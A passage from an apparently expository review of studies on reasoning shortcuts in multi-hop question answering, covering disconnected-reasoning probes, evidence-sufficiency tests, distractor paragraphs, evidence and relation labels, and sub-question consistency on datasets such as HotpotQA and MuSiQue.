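The probe keeps the answer the model was more confident in. Suppose that $f_1$ is about the Cold War and $f_2$ is about India. Without $f_1$, the model answers "India" with a confidence of 0.8, and without $f_2$, it answers "Korea" with a confidence of 0.3. The probe therefore keeps "India". This answer is correct, and the model never had both facts at once, so the question counts as answerable by disconnected reasoning.

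If a question has $n$ supporting facts, there are

$$2^{\,n-1} - 1$$

ways to split them into two groups: one for two facts, three for three facts and seven for four. The probe tries every split and keeps the best score, because a model might link two of three facts and guess the third.

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet. For each question, they took the lower of the model's ordinary score and its probe score as the part that disconnected reasoning could explain. Disconnected reasoning could explain 54.4 of XLNet's 71.9 points of answer F1, leaving 17.5 for combining facts. The older HotpotQA baseline, which they rebuilt, scored 60.2 and earned roughly as many points as XLNet by combining facts. Almost all of XLNet's improvement over the baseline could therefore have come from better disconnected reasoning.

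To check the probe, they trained a version of XLNet that reads each paragraph separately and so can't link facts across them. It scored nearly the same on the probe as on the ordinary questions, as expected if the probe is valid.

However, the probe measures what a model can do without linking the facts, which may differ from what it does when it has all ten paragraphs. It could link the facts when both are present and guess correctly when one is missing. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe is also unfair to models that already know a missing fact. And if a question contains redundant clues, even a perfect reader would get no credit for linking the paragraphs. The score of 17.5 therefore depends on HotpotQA's questions as much as on XLNet.

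### Why predicting supporting facts is not a safeguard

A model that has to name its supporting facts must find both pieces of evidence, but it can find each one separately. In the Cold War example, it can look for a sentence about the start of the Cold War and for a sentence about a country becoming independent. Together, these are the correct supporting facts, even though neither search used the other's result.

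Trivedi and colleagues tested how well XLNet could find supporting facts when trained on the probe's inputs, which never contain both gold paragraphs. They combined the facts it selected from the two inputs and compared them with the gold labels. XLNet scored 91.2 F1 on paragraphs and 75.7 on sentences. With ordinary training and all ten paragraphs, it scored 83.9 on sentences, while the original HotpotQA model scored about 67. A system could therefore beat the original model on supporting sentences by about nine points without connecting information across the two gold paragraphs.

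Joint training therefore does not reliably remove shortcuts, because a model can match the labels by learning a second shortcut for finding the first paragraph.

### Teaching a model to notice missing evidence

If a model treats the facts separately, removing one of them should hardly change what it does with the other. It will still choose India when the paragraph about the Cold War is gone. A model that links the facts should notice that it can no longer answer. Trivedi and colleagues turned this difference into a test, which they also used for training. They made three copies of each question:

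| Paragraph removed | Correct output |
|---|---|
| First gold paragraph | Evidence insufficient |
| Second gold paragraph | Evidence insufficient |
| A random distractor | Evidence sufficient, with the answer and the supporting facts |

Every copy has nine paragraphs, so a model can't judge sufficiency by counting them. If the model misjudges any of the three copies, it scores zero for the question, so a model that always outputs "sufficient" scores zero on every question. If it judges all three correctly, it receives its ordinary score on the last copy.

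In joint training, the model reads the same text as before but also predicts the labels. In the sufficiency test, the labels determine which text the model reads, which creates examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong output. The test requires only paragraph labels, and Trivedi and colleagues found the sentence labels too noisy for it.

They then measured how well disconnected reasoning can do on each version of HotpotQA. They trained XLNet on the probe inputs for each version, so it could learn to make the most of separate facts. Its answer F1 was 59.8 on ordinary HotpotQA and 40.7 on the version with the sufficiency test. The test also lowered the scores more than Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs did. On a joint score for answers and supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning reached 47 F1 with the fake paragraphs, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both.

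The new version is also harder for a model with ordinary access to the evidence. XLNet's exact match was about 18 points lower on it than on ordinary HotpotQA. Mistaken labels could explain some of this drop, because a distractor sometimes contains the same information as the missing paragraph. Mechanical Turk workers found such a substitute in 2 of 115 questions, and Trivedi and colleagues estimate from this that a person would lose about 6 points. They also tested whether the drop came simply from having to get three copies right by removing only a random distractor from each copy, and XLNet's score barely changed.

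These results concern the quality of the test. Trivedi and colleagues did not report how XLNet performed on ordinary HotpotQA questions after they trained it to recognise missing evidence, so there is no evidence here that the training made its answers more accurate.

Models can also use shortcuts to pass a sufficiency test. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish complete sets of MuSiQue passages from sets with one step removed. The classifier used only surface features, such as length and word overlap with the question, but ranked the complete set higher in about 92% of pairs. A missing gold passage makes the remaining text less similar to the question, and a model can detect that without following the reasoning.

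One alternative is to keep every passage and change a name. In the Radiohead example, replacing "Thom Yorke" with another name in the article that gives his date of birth would break the connection between the two articles. With edits of this kind, the surface classifier was right in only 57% of pairs. But the edits themselves can be detected. On 2,214 pairs from HotpotQA, a program that used only the probability a language model assigns to each passage, one passage at a time, picked out the unedited set 99.7% of the time.

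Han and colleagues therefore added a control in which the new name replaces the old one in both articles, so the text shows signs of editing but the chain is intact. On MuSiQue, every system trained with the broken chains also tended to reject these intact ones. The same systems responded strongly to the broken link on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the problem depends on the dataset. The control is also imperfect because it changes two passages, while the broken version changes one. When Han and colleagues matched the number of edits, the systems appeared more sensitive to the broken link.

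### Pseudo-labels instead of gold labels

*Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building contrasting examples without sentence labels. The method adds and removes sentences and infers which ones are evidence from the changes in a model's confidence.

It begins with a set $E$ that contains only the sentence with the answer. For each other sentence $S_i$ in the passage $D$, it computes a saliency score from the probability $P$ that the model gives to the correct answer $A$:

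$$\Delta P_{S_i} = \big[P(A \mid Q, S_i \cup E) - P(A \mid Q, E)\big] + \big[P(A \mid Q, D) - P(A \mid Q, D \setminus (S_i \cup E))\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much the sentence helps when the model has little other text to use. The second measures how much the model's confidence drops when this sentence and those already chosen are removed from the full passage. Each round adds the highest-scoring sentence to $E$. The process stops after five rounds, or earlier if the score becomes negative.

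Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about which country became independent when World War II ended. The answer sentence is that Korea became independent in 1945. Suppose the model gives "Korea" a probability of 0.50 from that sentence alone and 0.90 from the whole passage, which also names Korea elsewhere. Two candidate sentences might then score as follows:

| Candidate sentence | Probability with the answer sentence and the candidate | Probability with both removed from the passage | Saliency |
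|---|---|---|---|
| World War II ended in 1945 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 |
| A sentence about the weather | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.05 + 0.65 = 0.60 |

The method selects the sentence about the end of the war. On the training questions, it found 87% of the gold supporting facts, and 61% of the sentences it selected were gold. In a comparison on evidence selection, it had an F1 of 69.35, against 54.05 for an earlier method that only adds sentences.

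The selected sentences become evidence-positive examples, from which the model should answer confidently. Evidence-negative examples contain the answer but not enough support for it. They come in three forms:

- the answer sentence alone
- the answer sentence with irrelevant paragraphs
- one gold paragraph with an irrelevant one

A model that answers these confidently is probably using a shortcut. But simply penalising confidence on them could also make the model less confident when it has good evidence. Lee and colleagues therefore gave the model a second output that learns the shortcut on purpose, and trained the main output to differ from it:

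$$\hat{R} = \text{CE}(\hat{P}, A) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{P} \,\|\, P)$$

The cross-entropy term trains the biased output $\hat{P}$ to give the correct answer without sufficient evidence. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ grows as the main output $P$ moves away from $\hat{P}$, so subtracting it from the loss trains $P$ to differ from $\hat{P}$. Lee and colleagues hold $\hat{P}$ fixed in the divergence term, so only $P$ moves.

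They tested the model on HotpotQA's 7,405 development questions and on a challenge set of 1,653 of them. The challenge set contains only questions on which a model reading single paragraphs scored zero.

| Training | Original set, F1 | Challenge set, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence training | 66.42 | 40.75 |
| Evidence-negative examples only | 68.51 | 40.78 |
| Evidence-positive and evidence-negative examples | 70.21 | 44.57 |

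Evidence training raised F1 by 3.8 points on both sets. The single-paragraph model's score of zero is not evidence for or against the method's value, because of how Lee and colleagues chose the challenge questions. Even that model scored 30.07 when it received pairs of paragraphs. The comparisons within the table are fairer.

The middle row is surprising because the evidence-negative examples, the part of the method aimed at shortcuts, added only 0.03 points on the challenge set on their own. Almost all the gain appeared when training also included the evidence-positive examples. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning to answer from a short, relevant text, rather than from avoiding shortcuts. The two kinds of example may also work best together, since replacing the biased output with a simple penalty on confidence lowered the challenge score to 42.54.

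A separate result is better evidence that the model depended less on single paragraphs. When it was given only one paragraph at a time, its F1 on the original set fell to 32.61, while the single-paragraph model scored 68.65 under the same conditions. But that model had been trained on single paragraphs, so some of the difference comes from the kind of input each model was trained on.

Lee and colleagues describe their method as free of annotations, but it uses HotpotQA's gold paragraphs to build both kinds of example, so it removes only the need to mark sentences by hand. They also did not train an otherwise identical model on the gold sentences, so their results can't show whether pseudo-labels work as well as human ones.

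### Shortcuts in large language models

The studies below test whether large language models take reasoning shortcuts on HotpotQA. These models can answer its questions from a prompt, without training on the dataset, so they might avoid its shortcuts. The studies use supporting-fact labels to examine the models' behaviour without further training, so they don't measure the effect of training on the labels.

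Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) repeated two of the earlier tests in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.7 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 44.2 on the disconnected-reasoning probe, although the two sets of questions were not identical. The model evidently did not need HotpotQA's training set to benefit from the shortcuts. Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs did not lower its score, which was 50.3 without them and 51.7 with them. Two larger models did not get worse either.

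Those paragraphs match the question's wording but have no link to the rest of the text. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of false paragraphs that form a complete chain. One question was who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The correct answer is Adam Dawes, who remade *Spy Hunter*. The false paragraphs describe a 1983 combat game by Atari and its 2003 remake by "Jonathan Fields". GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields", although the question specified a game by Bally Midway, the only detail that distinguishes the true chain from the false one.

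Across all such questions, GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7. With four false paragraphs instead of two, it fell from 78.5 to 43.1, a relative loss of 45%. GPT-4 lost 14 points in this harder version. Connected false paragraphs lowered scores more than unconnected ones for most of the language models, with GPT-3.5 a slight exception. This suggests that the models follow links between paragraphs but overlook details that rule out a chain.

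Newer datasets can have the same weakness as HotpotQA. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, applied the probe to MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and divided each model's F1 on the probe by its ordinary F1. The highest ratio was 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG and 23.6% on questions that they generated and filtered themselves. Their questions were also much harder (the best answer score was 31.9, compared with 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG), so the low ratio doesn't mean that the models usually linked the facts successfully.

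*REALHOP* tests more recent models by deleting evidence. It takes the questions that a model answers correctly, removes the labelled evidence for one step and counts how often the model then fails. The table shows averages for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max:

| Dataset | Deletions that stop a correct answer | Accuracy with all the text | Accuracy after deleting other text | Accuracy after deleting evidence |
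|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |
| HotpotQA with the false chains of Bhuiya and colleagues | 48.9% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 44.8% |

On HotpotQA, the models still answered correctly after about five in six deletions. Deleting a similar amount of other text made almost no difference, so the missing evidence caused the losses. Even MuSiQue, which Trivedi and colleagues designed to require connected reasoning, reached only 27.4%. The last row suggests that the false chains confuse current models much less than they did 2024 models, although the samples and scoring methods differ.

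A model can still answer correctly after the labelled sentences are deleted because it remembers the answer, because other sentences contain the same evidence, or because a surface cue is enough. The deletion test can't distinguish between these causes. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a related shortcut, in which models that answer from memory directly associate the first and last entities in a chain. Performance falls nearly threefold when researchers exclude such associations.

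Some newer benchmarks try to block memory and surface cues together. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, replace the real entities in a chain with counterfactual ones and add false chains that branch off at different steps. *REALHOP* does much the same with MuSiQue and tests the ingredients separately on 73 questions:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy with all the text | Deletions that stop a correct answer |
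|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| New names and rewritten evidence | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| The same, with competing chains | 82.8% | 91.3% |

The new names and rewritten evidence more than doubled the effect of deletions and hardly reduced accuracy. A likely reason is that the model could rely less on memory, but the rewriting also split some facts into several parts that the model had to combine, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. The competing chains accounted for most of the remaining increase. Across all 790 rebuilt questions, 94.4% of deletions stopped the model from answering correctly, compared with 27.4% for the original questions.

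## Whether the gains survive changed paragraphs and changed questions

Jiang and Bansal tested whether supporting-fact labels make a model more robust to added fake paragraphs. In 2023, Ho and colleagues, who had earlier built 2WikiMultiHopQA, tested evidence labels more broadly. They trained one model with and without the labels and measured its accuracy on ordinary questions, questions whose paragraphs had added sentences, and altered questions. They also compared sentence labels with labels for single relations.

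### One model trained four ways

The model uses BigBird, a pretrained language model that can process long texts. It reads the selected paragraphs and predicts three things:

- the answer
- whether each sentence is a supporting fact
- which relation, if any, holds between each pair of named entities

For example, one article describes *Polish-Russian War* as a film directed by Xawery Żuławski, so the model should predict the relation "director" for the pair (*Polish-Russian War*, Żuławski). Because the order of a pair matters, $N$ entities form $N(N-1)$ pairs, or 870 pairs for a text with 30 entities. Most pairs have no relation to predict.

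Training reduces a joint loss like that of HotpotQA's original model, with an added term for mistakes about relations:

$$L = 4\,L_{\text{sentences}} + 15\,L_{\text{relations}} + L_{\text{answer}}$$

Ho and colleagues chose the weights after a few trial runs. They made the other three versions of the model by leaving out the sentence term, the relation term or both.

They took 167,454 training questions and 12,576 development questions, covering 33 types of relation, from 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their second dataset, HotpotQA-small, contains the 4,588 HotpotQA questions for which R4C has derivations, split into 3,671 for training and 917 for testing. They picked one of R4C's three derivations at random for each question and merged relations with similar wording, such as "is in" and "is located in". This still left 2,526 types of relation, with an average of fewer than two training questions per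 type.

The answer-only version also benefited indirectly from evidence labels. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a ranker trained to recognise paragraphs with supporting facts selected the input for every version. On HotpotQA-small, every version received only the gold paragraphs. The experiment therefore measures what the labels add to a reader whose input was already selected using them.

| Training | 2WikiMultiHopQA, EM | 2WikiMultiHopQA, F1 | HotpotQA-small, EM | HotpotQA-small, F1 |
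|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 72.03 | 77.87 | 52.89 | 66.43 |
| Answers and sentence labels | 72.82 | 78.65 | 54.42 | 69.03 |
| Answers and relation labels | 72.33 | 78.21 | 54.74 | 69.08 |
| Answers and both kinds of label | 73.60 | 79.37 | 54.74 | 69.44 |

Sentence and relation labels together raised answer F1 by 1.50 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 3.01 on HotpotQA-small. Sentence labels alone raised it by 0.78 and 2.60 points, about half of the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the larger dataset, and most of it on HotpotQA-small. Adding the more expensive relation labels then raised F1 by less than a point on either dataset.

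The gain may be larger on HotpotQA-small because the dataset has only 3,671 training questions, which leaves a model more to learn from additional information about each one. But 1.85 points of exact match on 917 questions is a difference of 17 correct answers, and Ho and colleagues trained each version only once, with a fixed random seed. The 2WikiMultiHopQA result is based on many more questions, but also on a single training run per version.

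### Adding sentences to the paragraphs

Supporting facts are often in the first sentence of a paragraph. Wikipedia biographies usually open with dates of birth and death, so the evidence for "Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln?" is in the first sentence of each man's article. A model trained on many such questions can learn to favour opening sentences. This position bias is strongest in comparison questions, and stronger in 2WikiMultiHopQA than in HotpotQA-small.

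To disrupt it, Ho and colleagues added text to every paragraph without changing the correct answers. They made four altered versions of each test set:

- AddUnrelated adds a sentence of 12 to 20 words from a collection of academic writing.
- AddRelated adds a harmless remark about the paragraph's subject, such as that a film is nice.
- Add2 adds the related sentence followed by the unrelated one.
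- Add2Swap adds the same two sentences in the opposite order.

They generated each version five times with different random choices and averaged the results. The table shows how much exact match fell, as a percentage of each model's score on the unaltered questions. A negative number means the score rose.

| Dataset and training | AddUnrelated | AddRelated | Add2 | Add2Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
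| 2WikiMultiHopQA, answers only | 13.40 | 3.55 | 12.32 | 18.99 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, with sentence labels | 11.00 | 4.16 | 11.22 | 17.62 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, with relation labels | 7.73 | 2.80 | 8.38 | 13.12 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, with both | 8.86 | 3.16 | 9.09 | 14.53 |
| HotpotQA-small, answers only | 3.01 | 4.04 | 1.65 | 3.96 |
| HotpotQA-small, with sentence labels | 1.13 | −0.51 | 0.08 | 1.77 |
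| HotpotQA-small, with relation labels | 6.73 | −0.92 | 4.02 | 6.89 |
| HotpotQA-small, with both | 5.05 | 1.26 | 1.83 | 3.58 |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, adding the unrelated sentence lowered the answer-only model's score by 13.40%, from 72.03 to about 62.4. The model trained with both kinds of label dropped by only 8.86%, from 73.60 to about 67.1, so its lead grew from 1.6 points to 4.7. The drops varied little across the five altered test sets, ranging from 13.1% to 13.8% for the answer-only model and from 8.4% to 9.1% for the model trained with both labels.

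On HotpotQA-small, the same labels increased the loss from 3.01% to 5.05%, a difference of about 11 questions. The model with both labels still scored slightly higher after the change, about 52.0 compared with 51.3, because it had started from a higher score. The loss also varied a lot with the sentences added, from 0.2% to 4.8% for the answer-only model and from 1.8% to 6.8% for the model with both labels.

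Ho and colleagues give two possible reasons for the inconsistent results on HotpotQA-small. The model predicted the full set of relations correctly for only 6.4% of questions, and these errors may have disrupted its answers. Alternatively, the position bias may have been too weak for the labels to make a difference.

The results with sentence labels alone fit the explanation about relations better. These labels reduced the loss on all four altered versions of HotpotQA-small, so the bias was apparently not too weak for labels to help. Relation labels alone increased the loss on three of the four. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model predicted relations well (76.7 F1, against about 31 on HotpotQA-small), relation labels gave the best protection. Noisy relation labels may therefore have cancelled out the benefit of the sentence labels. However, the differences are ten or twenty questions, so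 chance could plausibly explain much of the pattern.

Averages also conceal a large difference between question types. The next table gives exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA before and after adding the unrelated sentence, for the first of the five altered test sets:

| Training | Comparison, before | Comparison, after | Bridge, before | Bridge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 78.98 | 59.51 | 66.10 | 65.01 |
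| With sentence labels | 79.45 | 65.55 | 67.16 | 64.42 |
| With relation labels | 78.86 | 67.67 | 66.75 | 65.47 |
| With both | 80.35 | 69.38 | 67.84 | 65.72 |

All the added protection comes from comparison questions, where the model with both labels led by almost 10 points after the change. On bridge questions, its lead shrank from 1.74 points to 0.71, and the model with sentence labels fell slightly behind the one without labels. Since most supporting facts are in first sentences, learning to predict them may also encourage a model to rely on sentence position.

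The tests may not measure position bias alone. A related sentence moves the evidence just as an unrelated one does, but the answer-only model lost 3.55% with the related sentence and 13.40% with the unrelated one. The content of the unrelated text must have added to the loss, so the labels may help partly by making the model more resistant to irrelevant text.

Ho and colleagues conclude that evidence labels can reduce reasoning shortcuts. Their experiment supports this for one shortcut in comparison questions, a bias towards opening sentences, which is a different problem from skipping a hop. They also looked for answers surrounded by words from the question, as in the Tata Consultancy Services example, and found them in 151 of HotpotQA-small's 715 bridge questions and 56 of the bridge questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. They did not test whether the labels reduce a model's dependence on this clue.

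Training each version once is a particular weakness in a study of robustness. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) trained over 700 models because robustness varied so much with the random seed. Five altered test sets show how much the added sentences matter, but a second training run could still rank the versions differently.

### Altering the questions

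A model that correctly combines the facts should also answer simple variations of a question. Ho and colleagues altered all 12,576 development questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA. They inverted comparison questions, for example changing "Who was born first?" to "Who was born later?". They replaced each bridge question with one of the smaller questions needed to answer it, such as "Who is the father of Joan of Valois?".

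The changed questions for HotpotQA-small come from *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021), which describes a way to generate variations automatically. A program splits a question into steps, rules change those steps, and a language model turns the result back into a question. For example, one kind of change takes a question about how many teams a league started with and adds a step whose answer is yes or no. Of the 659 suitable questions, crowd workers had validated 134.

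| Training | 2WikiMultiHopQA, altered, F1 | HotpotQA-small, 659 altered questions, F1 | HotpotQA-small, 134 validated questions, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 46.07 | 51.23 | 46.69 |
| With sentence labels | 43.64 | 52.50 | 43.86 |
| With relation labels | 39.43 | 52.16 | 36.86 |
| With both | 42.74 | 51.14 | 38.22 |

The answer-only model lost almost 32 points of F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, even though the smaller questions require fewer steps than the originals. The models with evidence labels did worse. The version with both labels answered 4,300 questions exactly right, about 360 fewer than the answer-only version, and the choice of questions can't explain a gap that large.

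The evidence from HotpotQA-small is weaker. On the validated questions, the answer-only model scored 8.5 F1 points higher than the model with both labels, but it got only eight more answers exactly right (50 against 42). On the larger set of 659 questions, the four versions were within 1.4 points of one another, and sentence labels gave the highest F1. That set contains more badly generated questions, which may hide real differences. Overall, there is good evidence that the labels did not help with altered questions and some evidence that they hurt.

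#### Correct relations beside wrong answers

The model often predicted the right relation but still gave the wrong answer. When asked who directed *Polish-Russian War*, it correctly predicted that Xawery Żuławski was the director, but answered "Andrzej Żuławski", his father. Many questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA ask for a relative of a film's director, so the model may have followed that familiar pattern and named a relative instead of the director.

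On the altered 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, the version with both labels got all the relations right 6,450 times. It also answered correctly in 2,420 of these cases, or 37.5%. Ho and colleagues describe this as the share of cases in which correct relations contributed to finding the answer. But the overlap doesn't show that the relations contributed anything, because some correct answers would coincide with correct relations by chance. The following comparison is more informative:

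| Training | Correct answers when the relations are right | Correct answers when the relations are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With relation labels | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| With both kinds of label | 37.5% | 30.7% |

Getting the relations right made almost no difference to the chance of a correct answer for the model trained with relation labels alone, and a difference of about seven points for the model trained with both kinds of label. The model had learned to extract the facts, but its answers depended very little on them.

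Ho and colleagues offer three conjectures about why the labels did not help:

- Predicting a relation between two given names is a different task from answering a question in ordinary language.
- The relations leave out part of the reasoning, such as the comparison of two dates.
- The model does not learn the order of the relations in a chain.

The difference between the tasks is the most convincing explanation for the failures on smaller questions. The missing comparison could matter for inverted questions, but it can't explain the error about *Polish-Russian War*, where a single relation contains the whole answer. The order of relations also matters little when the question has only one step.

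#### Turning the relations into questions

Three of the same researchers had already tried training on relations in the form of questions. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, built a dataset called HieraDate from comparison questions about dates of birth and death. For a question about which of two people lived longer, it adds questions of three kinds:

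- extraction questions, such as when each person died
- reasoning questions, such as how old a person was at death or which of two ages is greater
- the inverted question, which asks who lived for a shorter time

The training set has 8,745 main questions and 49,500 of these additional ones. Adding all the questions that each system could handle raised F1 on the main questions from 77.1 to 82.7 for HGN, the system from *Hierarchical Graph Network*, and from 84.6 to 94.9 for NumNet+, a system for numerical questions. These gains are much larger than the 1.5-point gain from training on relations as labels.

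The results support the conjecture about the form of the task. Before training on HieraDate, HGN correctly judged whether one date comes before another only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. After training on questions in that form, it was always right. Training a model to answer the main questions does not automatically teach it to answer the simpler questions behind them.

It is less clear that the relations caused the improvement on the main questions. The training data also included an inverted version of every main question, which doubled the number of full comparison questions. No control was trained on the same number of ordinary questions instead. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa did find that each kind of additional question helped, but the benefit hardly extended beyond dates. When they added HieraDate to the usual training data, F1 rose from 81.1 to 81.4 on HotpotQA and from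 74.2 to 75.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and stayed at 82.1 on DROP.

The study also suggests that the variety of the training questions matters. After training on HotpotQA, HGN scored 94.6 F1 on HieraDate's extraction questions without having seen any of them. It scored only 64.6 after training on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the questions are more numerous but built from templates. The dataset may therefore explain much of the poor performance on smaller questions in the 2023 experiment, regardless of which labels the model trained with.

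### Whether systems can answer their own sub-questions

If a system answers a two-hop question by finding both facts, it should be able to answer a separate question about each fact. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, tested this on 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA. A program split each question into two sub-questions and took the entity linking the two gold paragraphs as the answer to the first. People then checked and corrected the results.

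A system was asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective, and it correctly answered "1999". When asked to name the film, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*. It could have found the year by looking for text about Guns N' Roses, without identifying the film.

Tang and colleagues tested three systems, and Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering*, later tested HGN and their own system, PCL, on the same questions:

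| System | Two-hop questions answered correctly | Share of these with at least one wrong sub-answer |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 58.1% | 60.4% |
| CogQA | 53.2% | 49.8% |
| DecompRC | 63.1% | 50.4% |
| HGN | 68.0% | 41.9% |
| PCL | 73.8% | 40.9% |

These figures use exact match, which can be too strict. For example, "1986 to 2013" counts as wrong if the recorded answer is "from 1986 to 2013". With a more lenient measure, the failure rate was about 49% for DFGN and 38–39% for CogQA and DecompRC. In the most common kind of failure, the system answered the second sub-question correctly but not the first, as in the Schwarzenegger example. Tang and colleagues noticed that the wording of the second sub-question often resembles the text around the answer, so a system can find the answer by matching words.

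A system may get a sub-question wrong because it trained on long two-hop questions and handles short ones badly, rather than because it relies on a shortcut. The results for PCL partly test this explanation. Deng and colleagues first trained PCL on the single-paragraph questions in SQuAD, then froze that part of the network and added new parts to learn HotpotQA. It answered more questions of every kind correctly than HGN, but its failure rate was only one point lower. Unfamiliarity with short questions is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures.

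The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of supporting-fact labels, because the systems differ in many other ways. DFGN, HGN and PCL all train on the labels, and their failure rates include both the highest and the lowest in the table. At most, the comparison shows that systems can score well on supporting facts and still be inconsistent from one step to the next. HGN, for example, reached 88.5 F1 on supporting sentences in HotpotQA's distractor test.

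Large language models are also inconsistent between a question and its parts. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models sometimes answer a two-hop question correctly without answering its parts correctly. In up to 18% of cases, they answer both parts correctly but get the whole question wrong. Asking in steps does not fix this when a model has no documents. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares direct questions with a procedure that inserts each answer into the next sub-question. According to its full title, the steps don't supply missing knowledge but do help models answer "I don't know".

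Correct intermediate steps also don't prove that a model is reasoning. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), language models trained to reason step by step took only correct steps on 94–100% of questions that compare two bridge chains, most of them from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The paper suggests that these questions name their entities explicitly and resemble patterns in the models' training text, so the models may get the steps right just by recognising the pattern.

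### Human rationales in other tasks

Studies of other language tasks provide better-controlled evidence about training on human labels. In these studies, a rationale is the part of a text that people mark as the reason for a decision, such as the word "dull" in a negative film review. Supporting facts are rationales made of whole sentences.

#### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, studied explanation regularisation. Unlike joint training, this method tries to change directly which words the model uses for its decision. It estimates how important each word was to the decision, giving scores $\hat{r}$, and penalises differences from the human marks $r$:

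$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Phi(\hat{r}, r)$$

The penalty $\Phi$ can be the average absolute difference between the model's importance scores and the human labels $r$. Suppose people marked only "dull" in "a truly dull film", so $r = (0,0,1,0)$. If the model's scores are $(0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4)$, the penalty is $(0.1+0.2+0.7+0.4)/4 = 0.35$. With scores of $(0, 0.1, 0.9, 0)$, it falls to 0.05.

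Joshi and colleagues combined three ways of estimating importance with six penalties and trained a model with each combination three times. None of the 18 combinations was significantly more accurate than a model without rationales on the datasets used for training, but many were on new datasets. For models trained on short film reviews, accuracy on long ones rose from 89.8% to as much as 96.7%. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best combination raised F1 on an unseen dataset from 46.2 to 55.3.

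These are the best of many results. One way of estimating importance often made the models worse, and with one penalty it reduced accuracy on the long reviews to 74.7%. Detailed human labels were not always necessary, since automatically marking words from a general list of emotional terms worked about as well on new review datasets as marking each training example individually.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) questions whether the models improved because they relied on the words people had marked. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz trained each version of a review classifier 15 times. Training with rationales raised average F1 on long film reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, but by less than a point on three other new datasets. Much of the average improvement came from fewer bad training runs.

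They then estimated word importance in ways that the training had not targeted. The training had targeted importance scores from the network's top layer, and it raised their agreement with the human marks from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Agreement changed much less on two measures that covered more of the network, from 59.0 to 64.5 and from 58.5 to 58.4. The model had apparently learned to reduce the penalty in its top layer while still relying on other words for its predictions.

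When Ferreira and colleagues forced a closer match to the human labels throughout the network, the classifier relied more on the marked words, but F1 on the long reviews fell to 89.6 with one method and 75.8 with another. As with disconnected reasoning, matching the labels does not guarantee that the model uses the evidence as people do.

#### Adding a misleading sentence

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by Chen, He and colleagues (2022) is the closest parallel to the altered paragraphs of Ho and colleagues. It includes two question-answering datasets, MultiRC and SQuAD. In its third dataset with evidence labels, FEVER, the task is to judge whether a text supports a claim. At test time, the researchers added a misleading sentence to each text. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, for example, the sentence could state that Jason Bourne was unmarried.

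They trained two kinds of model with and without evidence labels. The full-text model uses the labels for joint training, as HotpotQA's baseline does. The other model first selects some sentences and then bases its answer only on those. For SQuAD, which has no human evidence labels, they treated the sentence containing the answer as the evidence. The table shows scores before and after adding the misleading sentence:

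| Model | FEVER, accuracy | MultiRC, accuracy | SQuAD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no evidence labels | 90.7 → 77.9 | 70.7 → 63.0 | 87.2 → 59.1 |
| Full text, with evidence labels | 91.9 → 77.1 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 87.0 → 57.3 |
| Selected sentences, no evidence labels | 87.8 → 82.6 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
| Selected sentences, with evidence labels | 90.2 → 81.4 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 86.5 → 56.5 |

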